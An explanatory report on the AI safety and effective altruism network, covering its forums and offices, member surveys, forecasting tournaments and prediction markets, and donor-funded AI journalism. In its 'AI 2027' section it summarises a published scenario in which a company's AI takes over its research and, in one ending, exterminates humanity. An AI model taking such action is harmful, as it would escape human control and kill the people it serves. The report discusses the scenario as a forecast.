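Field-builders cannot control what their recruits do next. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu and two others from Epoch AI launched Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate as much human work as possible. People on the movement's forum were angry. One argued that research groups need staff who disagree about AI risk, to guard against bias, but that colleagues will share information with the less worried staff only if they trust them not to use it to speed up AI.

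Jacob Coxon quit a research job at Anthropic in September 2026 over safety, then spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

### Forums and offices

Between conferences, people keep in touch on the EA Forum, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, and LessWrong, which belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, headed by Oliver Habryka. Readers vote on posts on both sites, and votes from users who have earned many points count for more, so established members have extra influence over what newcomers see first. The system also lets someone with no degree or title get noticed by writing well, and employers in the field read the forums.

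The EA Forum has a modest regular audience. In the year to August 2023, about 13,700 people used it while logged in. About 5,700 of them did so on at least ten days, and 4,400 wrote a comment. FTX collapsed during that year, which may well have raised the numbers.

Much of the rest happens in Berkeley, California. Lightcone owns Lighthaven, a former inn where it hosts conferences and workshops. Constellation, a shared office that grew out of Redwood Research, houses METR and other safety groups, and some employees of AI companies also work there. Lightcone closed its own shared office in 2023, partly because Habryka and a colleague had come to doubt that making the field bigger and better connected was doing good.

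People who share an office hear over lunch about jobs that have not been advertised yet, or learn that a certain researcher is careless. These conversations also affect funding. A programme officer who approves a grant within days has no time to get to know a stranger, so relies on what acquaintances think of the applicant. An equally good researcher in Nairobi or Warsaw has fewer people to vouch for them.

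### The study by Ahmed and colleagues

The fullest academic account of all this is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton. Navaie describes it as an ethnography, meaning a study that tries to understand a group by closely observing what it does. Ahmed and colleagues asked how the AI safety community develops and keeps itself going, and looked for the answer in four places, or "sites":

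- **Online community-building.** Web forums and career advice draw people in, teach them the vocabulary and point them to jobs.
- **Forecasting.** Members publish dates and probabilities for advanced AI, which others can use when they choose a career or a grant.
- **Research papers.** Researchers turn a moral worry about the future into technical problems that an engineer can work on now.
- **Prize competitions.** Donors set a question and pay for the best answers. In September 2022, for example, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its mind about AI, seven weeks before FTX went bankrupt.

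Their main claim is that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. The four sites reinforce one another. For example, a student changes career because of a forecast, then writes a paper that is used in the next forecast. Members then spread out through companies, universities and policy groups, so their ideas keep reaching the wider debate about AI. Navaie adds that the study notes a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and sees a risk that everyone will come to think alike.

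Ahmed and colleagues' description is convincing and fits the job histories and grants well. But they chose to describe one community in depth and did not examine others, such as AI ethics, in the same way, so they cannot show that any of what they describe is unusual. Particle physicists, for example, also have their own jargon, train their own successors and trust colleagues they know.

The study also cannot show whether the forums convince people that AI is dangerous or attract people who already think so. To find out, researchers would have to question people before they joined and follow them for years, along with similar people who never joined. Even if a group is very close-knit, that doesn't show that it is wrong about AI.

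*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship across more than 6,000 papers in AI safety and AI ethics, and finds that over 80% of collaborations stay within one field. AI ethics researchers, then, also write mostly with each other. Co-authorship data can't show whether they share donors and offices to the same degree as safety researchers. Princeton's centre for information technology policy has listed a companion project by Ahmed's group on the working habits of alignment researchers, but it covers only the safety side.

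### Who the members are

Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, has surveyed effective altruists since 2014. In *2024 version of the EA Survey*, the group appealed for money to cover half the cost of that year's survey. The movement's own EA Infrastructure Fund had already covered the other half. The 2024 survey got 2,078 responses.

| | Earlier survey | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 75.9% (2014) | 68.8% |
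| White | 88.5% (2017) | 75.0% |
| Average age | 27.4 (2014) | 32.4 |

About 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left and 4.5% on the right, and most of the others were centrist or libertarian. Almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. That is roughly what one would expect of a movement that focused its early efforts on places like Oxford and Harvard and has grown partly through friends of friends.

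Rethink Priorities says it doesn't know how representative the sample is, because nobody has a list of all effective altruists. People on the edge of the movement are probably less likely to take the survey. The number of people who answered the gender question fell by 41% from 2022, so small changes since then may only reflect who replied. Nolan and Forlini still used the 2024 figures in September 2026.

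### A movement without a leader

Many members dislike hearing all this described as one organisation. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian non-profit and attended the New York conference in October 2026, said in the AFP report on eNCA that effective altruism is "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement", and that people can interpret those values differently. The movement has no leader or spokesperson. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks this is good, even if it means "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

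Nobody can give orders to the whole movement. MIRI, for example, wants to stop the work that Anthropic does, although both grew out of the same circles. But the movement still has gatekeepers. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the main forum and chooses who attends the EA Global conference, and Moskovitz and Tuna help fund almost every stage of recruitment. Anyone the Centre turns away from the conference can still read the forums for free, but will have a harder time meeting the people who hire.

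## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Donors who fund work to prevent catastrophes cannot count how many a grant prevented, so they have to trust somebody's judgement about the future. Effective altruists and rationalists firmly believe that people judge better when they state their beliefs as probabilities and lose something when they turn out wrong. Donors in the network have paid for forecasting platforms, which collect and score probability estimates without trading. They have also backed prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so anyone can read the price as a probability.

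### Hanson's case for betting

Much of the enthusiasm for prediction markets goes back to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), he complained that academics get ahead by telling a good story, whether or not it later proves right. He proposed "idea futures", markets in which scientists would bet on how a dispute would turn out and newspapers would print the odds.

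One of his examples is Alfred Wegener, the German meteorologist who argued in 1915 that continents drift. Geologists called this impossible, and Wegener died in 1930, about thirty years before they accepted the idea. With idea futures, Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds of one to four, claiming at least a 20% chance of being right. His opponents would have had to bet against him to push the odds down, because ignoring him would have let the 20% stand.

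A version of Hanson's essay *Idea Futures* ran in Extropy, a magazine for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. In November 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky became the main writers of a new blog, Overcoming Bias, which the Alignment Forum describes as the blog of the Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky's posts there became LessWrong's first material, according to the EA Forum. Many of the people who later built AI safety institutes were therefore reading about betting markets before effective altruism had a name.

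Econlib (2013) quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok's slogan that a bet is a tax on bullshit. Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, thinks scholars should be ashamed if they won't bet publicly on their views. Tyler Cowen, at the same university, fears that such a norm would tax ideas in general. Caplan replies in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that it taxes only people who think out loud and then won't back down when someone points out a mistake.

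In *Some points on betting*, Eli Dourado mostly agrees with Tabarrok but worries that a duty to bet would push people into repeating conventional views. This is a problem for Hanson, who wanted to protect people like Wegener. Someone with twenty strange theories, one of them right, could make money at long odds and still lose nineteen bets in public.

### How the market maker turns trades into a probability

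An ordinary market needs two people who disagree about the same question at the same time, and most questions attract too few traders. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) solves this with a market maker, a program that always offers to trade. A sponsor who wants to know the answer covers the program's losses.

Take a market on whether a certain law will pass. A "yes" share pays $1 if it does and a "no" share pays $1 if it doesn't. Traders hold *y* "yes" shares and *n* "no" shares between them. The market maker keeps track of one number, in a form that *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (2009) credits to Chen and Pennock:

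C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A trader pays the value of C after the trade minus its value before. The price of the next sliver of a "yes" share is:

price = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The "yes" and "no" prices always add up to 1. The sponsor chooses b, which determines how far a trade of a given size moves the price.

Let b be 100. Before anyone trades, C = 100 ln 2 ≈ 69.3 and the price is 0.50. Then Mia buys 50 "yes" shares:

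C = 100 ln(e^0.5 + 1) ≈ 97.4

cost = 97.4 − 69.3 ≈ $28.1

new price = 1.65 / 2.65 ≈ 0.62

Mia paid about 56 cents a share because the price rose as she bought. If the law passes, she makes about $21.90, and if it fails, she loses $28.10. If she thinks the law has a 62% chance of passing, her shares are worth about $31 to her, so she expects to gain about $3. She stops buying because the next share would cost 62 cents, which is what she thinks it is worth, so the market price now matches her honest estimate.

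Tom, who thinks the chance is 50%, then buys 50 "no" shares for about $21.90, which brings the price back to 0.50. The two traders have paid $50 in total, and one of them will collect $50 whatever happens to the law, so the sponsor loses no money. The sponsor has also gained no information, because the price is back where it was.

The sponsor loses money only when traders move the price towards the actual outcome. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) explains that this loss cannot exceed b times the natural logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. Here the limit is 100 ln 2, or about $69.3. With b at 1,000, Mia's 50 shares would have moved the price only to 0.51, and the sponsor could have lost up to about $693.

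Hanson also proved that the logarithmic rule lets someone bet on what will happen if a law passes without changing the estimate of whether it will pass. That matters to people who want governments to use markets for advice. According to Hoskin (2026), in *Polymarket is America, America is Polymarket*, Hanson helped with one attempt, the Policy Analysis Market, which the research arm of the US Department of Defense started in 2001 to forecast events in the Middle East. The department cancelled it in 2003 after senators objected that people would be betting on terrorist attacks.

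### Who pays for the forecasters

| Venture | What it does | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Forecasting platform | Co-founder Anthony Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk | Grants, including from Coefficient Giving |
| Manifold | Prediction market that uses play money | Austin Chen, James Grugett and Stephen Grugett founded it | Early money from the FTX Future Fund |
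| Manifund | Charity that passes on donations | Chen runs it | Donors who give through it |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Experiments on how to forecast better | Philip Tetlock is chief scientist | Mostly Coefficient Giving |
| Manifest | Yearly conference on forecasting | Grew out of Manifold and Manifund | Tickets and sponsors |

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that a small share of volunteers consistently predicted world events much better than the rest, and he called them superforecasters. Open Philanthropy started funding forecasting projects in 2015, and its grantmakers often write down predictions about the grants they approve. In early 2024 it made forecasting a separate focus area with two full-time staff, one from the Global Priorities Institute. Several readers of the announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, doubted that forecasting was a good use of charitable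 money.

Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) records the largest of these grants that is easy to trace, $10.08 million over three years. The institute therefore depends on one donor about as heavily as most AI safety groups do. It also studies the questions that donor's AI budget is based on, which would give it an incentive to find that AI is dangerous, although its best-known results pointed to the opposite conclusion.

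### Manifund and the hiring of Caroline Ellison

Manifund copied the FTX Future Fund's regranting on a smaller scale. Longterm Wiki's *Manifund* puts each regrantor's budget at $50,000 to $400,000 and the 2023 total at $2.06 million, of which about 40% went to AI safety. Manifund also acts as the legal home for projects that aren't registered charities, and handles logistics for the blogger Scott Alexander's grants programme.

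In September 2026 Manifund revealed that it had hired Caroline Ellison, who had run Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, and gone to prison for her part in the FTX fraud. She began a work trial on 13 July and a full-time job on 10 August, but users knew her only as "Carol" until 11 September. A job advertisement, *Work at Manifund or Mox* (Carol N, 2026), appeared eight days before the announcement.

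Chen gave his reasons in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026). He had liked Ellison's old blog and invited her to that year's Manifest, where she came to his booth and asked about a job. He felt "a keen debt" to the Future Fund, which had put early money into Manifold, paid for the retreat that drew him into effective altruism and funded the conference where he met his wife. Ellison had also built a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions worth five or six figures. Chen apologised for the pseudonym but still thought it was right to use one.

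One commenter asked whether Chen had advertised the job or considered anyone else. Another expected the damage to spread to other effective altruist organisations. Chen later said that he had been open to the idea because of his debt to the fund, and that he hired her because of her trial and interview. Jacobin used the episode to illustrate its argument that the movement mostly pays for its own circle. A single salary isn't enough to show where the movement's money goes. The hire does fit the complaint that acquaintances count for too much, since she got the job through a blog, a party invitation and a shared past, and many employers would have rejected her at once.

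### Manifest and its speakers

Manifest takes place at Lighthaven, Lightcone's site in Berkeley. In June 2024 the Guardian reported that the speakers had included several people known for promoting eugenics or claims about race and intelligence. One was Richard Hanania, who had written for white nationalist websites under a pseudonym in his twenties and has since disowned those articles. The Guardian also reported that FTX's administrators were trying to recover about $5 million from Lightcone.

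The organisers replied that they had not chosen anyone for their views on race, and that most sessions were about other things. On the EA Forum, some attendees said that conversations there had made them uncomfortable and that the guest list would drive people away. Others thought that a conference about testing beliefs should tolerate offensive ones. An invitation to speak is better evidence of agreement than a ticket is, because someone had to decide to invite the speaker.

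### How far Kalshi and Polymarket belong

Two companies have turned prediction markets into a large business. The industry's trading volume reached almost $64 billion in 2025, four times the 2024 figure, according to In These Times' *The Explosive Growth of Prediction Markets*. People around LessWrong had been promoting the idea for twenty years, but that does not mean the companies are theirs.

| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
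|---|---|---|
| Founders | Tarek Mansour and Luana Lopes Lara | Shayne Coplan |
| Investors include | Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, Paradigm | Founders Fund, Intercontinental Exchange, 1789 Capital, Vitalik Buterin |
| Advisers include | Donald Trump Jr. | Donald Trump Jr., Nate Silver |

Most of this money has no connection with effective altruism. Intercontinental Exchange owns the New York Stock Exchange. 1789 Capital, the firm of Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, invested tens of millions of dollars in Polymarket in August 2025, when he joined Polymarket's advisory board. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Tallinn is among the two companies' announced investors.

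Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is the clearest exception. He was one of MIRI's two big cryptocurrency donors in 2021. Peter Thiel, who partly owns Founders Fund, also gave money to MIRI in its early years. But he now attacks people who want to slow AI down, so the connection through him between MIRI and Polymarket links organisations with opposite aims.

The enthusiasm is shared. Coplan has credited Hanson's writing as an inspiration, and Silver, the election forecaster, has spoken at Manifest. But in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) could not remember whether anyone at that year's conference had discussed the boom in commercial markets. "It didn't even register," he wrote, because everyone wanted to talk about AI systems that forecast. Some of those systems trade on the commercial markets, and one founder told Alexander that his had turned $35 into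 $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Some people in this circle therefore use Kalshi to earn money, much as a hedge fund uses a stock exchange.

The market companies and effective altruists have also diverged politically. Federal regulators under Trump have gone to court to defend the companies against state gambling laws, while other officials in his administration attack effective altruists by name.

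### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The forecasts that matter most in arguments about AI come from outside the platforms and markets. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. The institute paid them for accuracy and for writing arguments that persuaded others.

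The institute published the medians in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. "Catastrophe" meant an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The organisers had hoped that four months of argument would bring the two groups closer to agreement. Alexander's post *The Extinction Tournament* reports that it didn't, and that few people changed their minds. Some participants blamed the format, in which they exchanged written comments with mostly anonymous teammates who might take a week to reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

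There are good reasons not to treat the 3% as neutral scientific opinion. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts willing to spend months debating existential risks were probably also more worried about them than their colleagues were. Estimates this small also depend on how the question is worded. In a separate survey of the public, estimates were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds, such as one in 10,000, instead of a percentage. People who work with probabilities every day should be less prone to this effect, but nobody has measured how much less.

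The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is almost four times the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill assume in their case for spending on AI safety, so a donor can agree with the sceptics in this tournament and still accept that case, provided the spending works. But the estimate is far below the one in ten that Ord gave in *The Precipice* for existential risk from AI over the coming century. Critics of AI alarm therefore got one of their most useful numbers from Coefficient's grantee.

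By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group had given to AI results as good as those that occurred:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
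| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by much more than experts. This does not necessarily mean that the experts are more likely to be right about extinction, because experts were also too optimistic about green technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable power would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, and AI did progress fast.

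Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a rule that extends the current trend. The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their views on long-term risk.

A later study by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. In the 2022 tournament, though, the people most and least worried about AI had mostly agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If people who disagree about 2100 have similar expectations for the years before it, events in those years will provide little evidence about who is right.

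### "AI 2027"

Far more people have read "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander and four others released in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI over safety, and another author, Eli Lifland, has an excellent forecasting record. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. Early in 2027, its AI takes over the company's programming and, soon afterwards, its research. In one ending, the United States races China and the AI exterminates humanity. In the other, the company slows down in time, and a small committee gains enormous power. Vice President JD Vance said he had read it.

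A detailed story is easier to picture than a probability, but every added detail makes the whole less likely. Twenty steps that are each 90% likely, given the ones before, have only a 12% chance of all happening (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Kokotajlo and his co-authors knew this. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and some of the others' were later. Most readers missed that distinction because of the title, AI 2027.

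The estimates behind the story were also criticized. A physicist who blogs as titotal showed that one version of the timeline model produced superhuman programming within a few years almost regardless of how capable it assumed AI was at the start. The model's developers revised it, and in late 2025 they moved their dates back. The following year, AI again progressed faster than most forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters, human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These famous mathematical problems each carry a $1 million prize, and AI had solved one by the end of November.

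### AI forecasters catch up with the best humans

On ordinary forecasting questions, AI systems now equal or beat top humans. As evidence, Alexander cites ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, and the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark* records a $100,000 grant for ForecastBench. The best systems are frontier models inside a program that makes them research a question step by step, and unmodified chatbots are only about six months behind.

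Alexander asked one of these systems how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It answered 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A competitor's system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, though forecasters who have read the same evidence can all be wrong.

In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute in about 2025, the AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Donors would most like help with this kind of question, because they want to know what will change if a project gets the money. The systems have also underestimated AI progress, as people have.

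Alexander points out that politicians rarely take forecasts seriously, but that rationalists and effective altruists, the people most involved in AI safety, readily do. Automated forecasts of AI, whether good or bad, could therefore influence grant decisions very quickly.

### Why a market cannot price extinction

Suppose a market sells a "yes" share that pays $1 if humanity dies out by 2100. Nobody will be there to collect. A buyer who puts the chance of extinction at *p* should value the share at:

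p × (value of $1 to the buyer after extinction) = p × 0 = 0

Traders have the same incentive to buy a contract on extinction whether they think its probability *p* is 50% or one in a million, so the price doesn't measure what they believe. Hanson's market maker can't fix this. If Mia thinks extinction is 62% likely and the price is 0.50, she still has no reason to buy.

The "no" share has a different defect. It pays only in a world where people can spend the money, so everyone should agree that it will pay and differ only in how long they are willing to wait. At 4% interest, a dollar in 2100 is worth between five and six cents today, so even someone certain that humanity will survive would refuse to pay 99 cents for the share. Points on a forecasting platform don't help either, because a user who wrongly predicts survival will never see a worse score.

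One way round the problem is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. If AI has not ended the world by 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. This looks like a loan at about 5.5% a year, and what it reveals depends on what else Yudkowsky could have done. If he could have borrowed at 2% above inflation, he would have owed about $129 in 2030 instead of $200. Caplan's terms are better for him only if he expects to escape repayment often enough:

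$200 × (1 − p) < $129, so p > 35%

But people also make such bets for publicity or friendship, and the lender has to trust the borrower for thirteen years.

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at interest rates instead. People who expect to die soon, or to be much richer soon, should save less, which would push long-term rates up. In early 2023 they argued that rates were too low for investors to be expecting either. Their test doesn't depend on a payout after the end of the world, but it can't distinguish fear of extinction from hope of enormous growth, and investors can be wrong.

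The Forecasting Research Institute has explored "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other careful forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to think hard about questions whose answers can never be checked. It also rewards them for agreeing with their peers, which Hanson had complained about in academia in 1990.

### Insiders and second thoughts

The commercial markets have had trouble even with questions that do get an answer. In February 2026 OpenAI dismissed an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets. In July it emerged that a White House teleprompter operator had made about $100,000 on Kalshi by betting on which words the president would say.

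Some enthusiasts, including Hanson, defend insider trading because it makes prices more accurate. Whether it does harm depends partly on who loses money. With Hanson's market maker, an insider who knows that the law will pass can make at most $69.3, which comes from a sponsor who set up the market to buy that information. Kalshi and Polymarket mostly match customers with one another, so an insider's profit comes from other customers, who may stop trading once they realise this. In April 2026 Bloomberg analysed every Polymarket account active since the start of 2025. Most of the profit had gone to a tiny group of apparently automated traders, and everyone else had lost a combined $131 million.

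Bettors can also try to change the record of what happened. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Jerusalem. More than $14 million on Polymarket depended on whether a missile had got through that day. People who stood to lose asked him to rewrite the report, offered him money and then threatened his life. Mike Masnick describes the episode in Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026). He had been interested in the idea of such markets for years because he thought real money would reward the truth.

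In 2008 the economist Justin Wolfers, along with Tetlock, Hanson and other well-known academics, signed a statement in *Science* that asked regulators to loosen restrictions on prediction markets. In Platypus Economics's *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They've Become* (2026), Wolfers still credits the markets with beating the polls. But roughly 90% of the money bet on Kalshi and Polymarket now goes on sport, and he calls the result "a backdoor sportsbook". As a teenager in Australia, Wolfers worked for bookmakers and once placed a $5 bet for a colleague who didn't gamble. Six months later the colleague was betting thousands on each race and stealing from his family.

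## Journalism and video paid for by the same donors

Some of the donors who fund AI safety research also pay for journalism about AI. The best-funded recipient is probably the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that trains reporters and pays their salaries while they work at outlets such as NBC News, Bloomberg and Time. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* puts the centre's income from 2022 to 2026 at $26.0 million. Coefficient Giving provided $23.1 million of that (89%) and Jaan Tallinn $2.1 million (8%).

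This is a small amount of money for AI safety but a large amount for journalism. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* points out that NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after it took on a reporter whose salary Tarbell paid.

### Magazines and news sites

Vox, an American news site, launched a section called Future Perfect in October 2018. Nieman Lab's *Will Vox’s new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018) quotes the section's founders complaining that traditional news sections neglected some important topics. In *Vox has a new department, Future Perfect, covering the world*, one of the section's new writers told the EA Forum that it would approach the world "from an effective altruist perspective". Piper's talk about the section's first year, *Future Perfect*, traces the first rumours of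 it to an EA Global conference.

The Rockefeller Foundation, which is not part of the movement, helped pay for the launch of Vox's Future Perfect section. In August 2022 Bankman-Fried's family foundation gave Future Perfect a grant for a reporting project, which Vox put on hold when FTX collapsed. The BEMC Foundation of James McClave, an early investor in Anthropic, is a later funder, and Vox mentions this in articles about AI. Vox (2026) says in its ethics guidelines that such money does not affect its editorial independence. The section had its outlook while a foundation outside the movement was funding it, so the movement's money probably did not create that outlook.

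Three other publications have closer ties to Coefficient:

- **Asterisk**, a quarterly magazine of long essays, started in November 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy.
- **The Argument**, a centre-left site where Kelsey Piper now works, received $1 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2025. The grant was for journalism about abundance, progress and economic growth, but the site has also published articles such as "We need to be able to sue AI companies".
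- **AI Frontiers** publishes essays by outside experts. Its publisher is the Center for AI Safety, whose main funder is Coefficient.

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, AI Frontiers published *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), an attack on the movement. Coefficient's funding evidently did not prevent this. The article is weaker evidence that the site is independent of its publisher, the Center for AI Safety, because Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, had recently made a similar attack there.

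### YouTube

Open Philanthropy has given several million dollars to Kurzgesagt, a German studio whose science channel has more than 20 million subscribers. It has also funded Rational Animations, which makes cartoons about rationalist and longtermist ideas. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who explains AI alignment on YouTube. 80,000 Hours makes its own videos, and in July 2025 it launched a channel called AI in Context. Millions of people have watched the channel's first film, which is about the "AI 2027" scenario.

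A reporter in a newsroom has to satisfy an editor the donor did not choose. Most YouTube channels have no such editor, so the donor's choice of whom to fund matters more.

### How Tarbell chooses and places reporters

Cillian Crosson founded Tarbell in 2022 after taking part in a charity incubator. Its fellowship grew from seven reporters in 2024 to 16 in 2025. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, applicants take a work test, then interview with Tarbell and finally with newsrooms. Fellows spend three months on a course about AI and journalism, and nine months in a newsroom. They earn between $75,000 and $135,000, depending on experience and city.

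A newsroom can therefore reject a candidate, but it only meets those Tarbell has already approved. According to the Washington Examiner, Tarbell says on its website that it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". That is hard to reconcile with its call for applications on the EA Forum, *Tarbell Fellowship 2025*, which described the ideal applicants as "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". A year later, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* asked instead for people "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence". The new wording is more neutral, though someone who thinks AI is mostly hype might still not apply.

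Once fellows start work, the newsroom's editors assign and edit their stories. Crosson describes two firewalls, one between donors and Tarbell and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Tarbell names every donor who gives more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. It also refuses money from companies that develop frontier AI and, at present, from their employees.

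Tarbell does not accept donations from Anthropic employees, but this rule does not cover the company's investors. Tallinn and Moskovitz, both early investors in Anthropic, have provided most of Tarbell's budget. Tallinn gave it $807,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in September 2026.

The firewalls can also do little to limit the influence of Tarbell's own aims, and a donor who shares those aims has no need to ask for a particular story. In an appeal for donations, the Tarbell Center listed journalists' scepticism about transformative AI among the reasons newsrooms would fail to cover the subject urgently enough. It wanted every major newsroom to have a team that understood AI's "societal-scale risks", and it hoped to support 10,000 stories by 2030.

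One donor to that appeal was Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluator Apollo Research, who recommended $10,000. Tarbell's reporters had interviewed him, and he thought they asked better and more critical questions than their senior colleagues. He may be right, but he was also a source paying for the reporters who quoted him. Tarbell returned all $28,650 from the appeal in September 2026 because it had raised the money on Manifund, which had just hired Caroline Ellison.

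### Grants for stories and newsrooms

Tarbell also gives grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for individual stories. The Future of Life Institute gave $150,000 towards these grants in February 2025. Creative Writing News lists five judges, all journalists. They include Shakeel Hashim, who edits Tarbell's publication Transformer, and Casey Newton, who founded the newsletter Platformer.

In October 2026 Tarbell announced a much larger programme for whole newsrooms and shows, worth at least $10 million by the end of 2027. A year earlier it had planned a $500,000 pilot. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, names the first two recipients. The American public broadcaster NPR gets $250,000 for a team that covers power and influence, and "Machine Gods", a video podcast by Newton and Kevin Roose, gets $480,000. The programme's priorities include lobbying, AI in China,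 AI's effects on work and investigations of frontier AI companies.

Newton had helped choose who got Tarbell's story grants before his own show received one of Tarbell's first big grants. Roose told the news site Semafor that Newton had worked with Tarbell before, through Platformer, and that Tarbell had not interfered in editorial decisions. Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, and Newton discloses this at the top of columns such as *What was Hard Fork?* (2026).

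In *Introducing Machine Gods*, Newton and Roose (2026) promise to take warnings of catastrophe seriously, because the people who issue them "have been right about a lot of things for a long time". They also want to ask what could go right, and they dislike journalism that leaves its audience hopeless. They took the same approach on their previous show, at The New York Times, so the grant is unlikely to have changed their minds, though it lets them reach more people with the opinions they already had.

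### When Transformer reports on its own funder

Transformer began as a newsletter by Hashim, a former head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism. A Tarbell residency in 2024 turned it into a permanent job. It had just over 6,000 subscribers in September 2025, but it is written for people who make decisions about AI.

Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* states the publication's view that AI might soon reshape society and could be very dangerous. Transformer's funders have no part in choosing or reviewing stories, and it discloses the relationship whenever it reports on them. Staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company directly, which is stricter than Newton's practice of disclosing the relationship and still covering the company. Transformer does not disclose friendships,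 which matter a good deal in this network.

Transformer's March 2026 article on where Anthropic employees' donations might go was a hard test of these rules because it covered Coefficient, which pays most of Transformer's costs and could receive some of the new money. Transformer discloses in brackets that Coefficient is its primary funder when the article first mentions Coefficient's history. It also discloses gifts to Tarbell from Jeff Kaufman, whom it interviewed, and from Longview Philanthropy, though it added the Longview gift only in an update on 12 March. A footnote gives Tarbell's rule against donations from AI companies and their staff.

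The article is critical of Coefficient. It warns of groupthink if donors leave their decisions to Coefficient's advisers, and it quotes Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US, who has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

Yet the article never mentions that Moskovitz, whom it describes as Coefficient's biggest funder, had invested in Anthropic. Because the article is about Anthropic's money and the charities that check the company, this omission is more serious than the late disclosure about Longview. Transformer followed its rules, which require it to name its funders but not to disclose what they own.

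### The complaint to NBC, and other disputes

In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had been making legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, a Tarbell fellow, rather than about the facts. One of the non-profits in the story was the Future of Life Institute, a Tarbell donor. NBC added a disclosure. Semafor broke the news of the complaint in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025).

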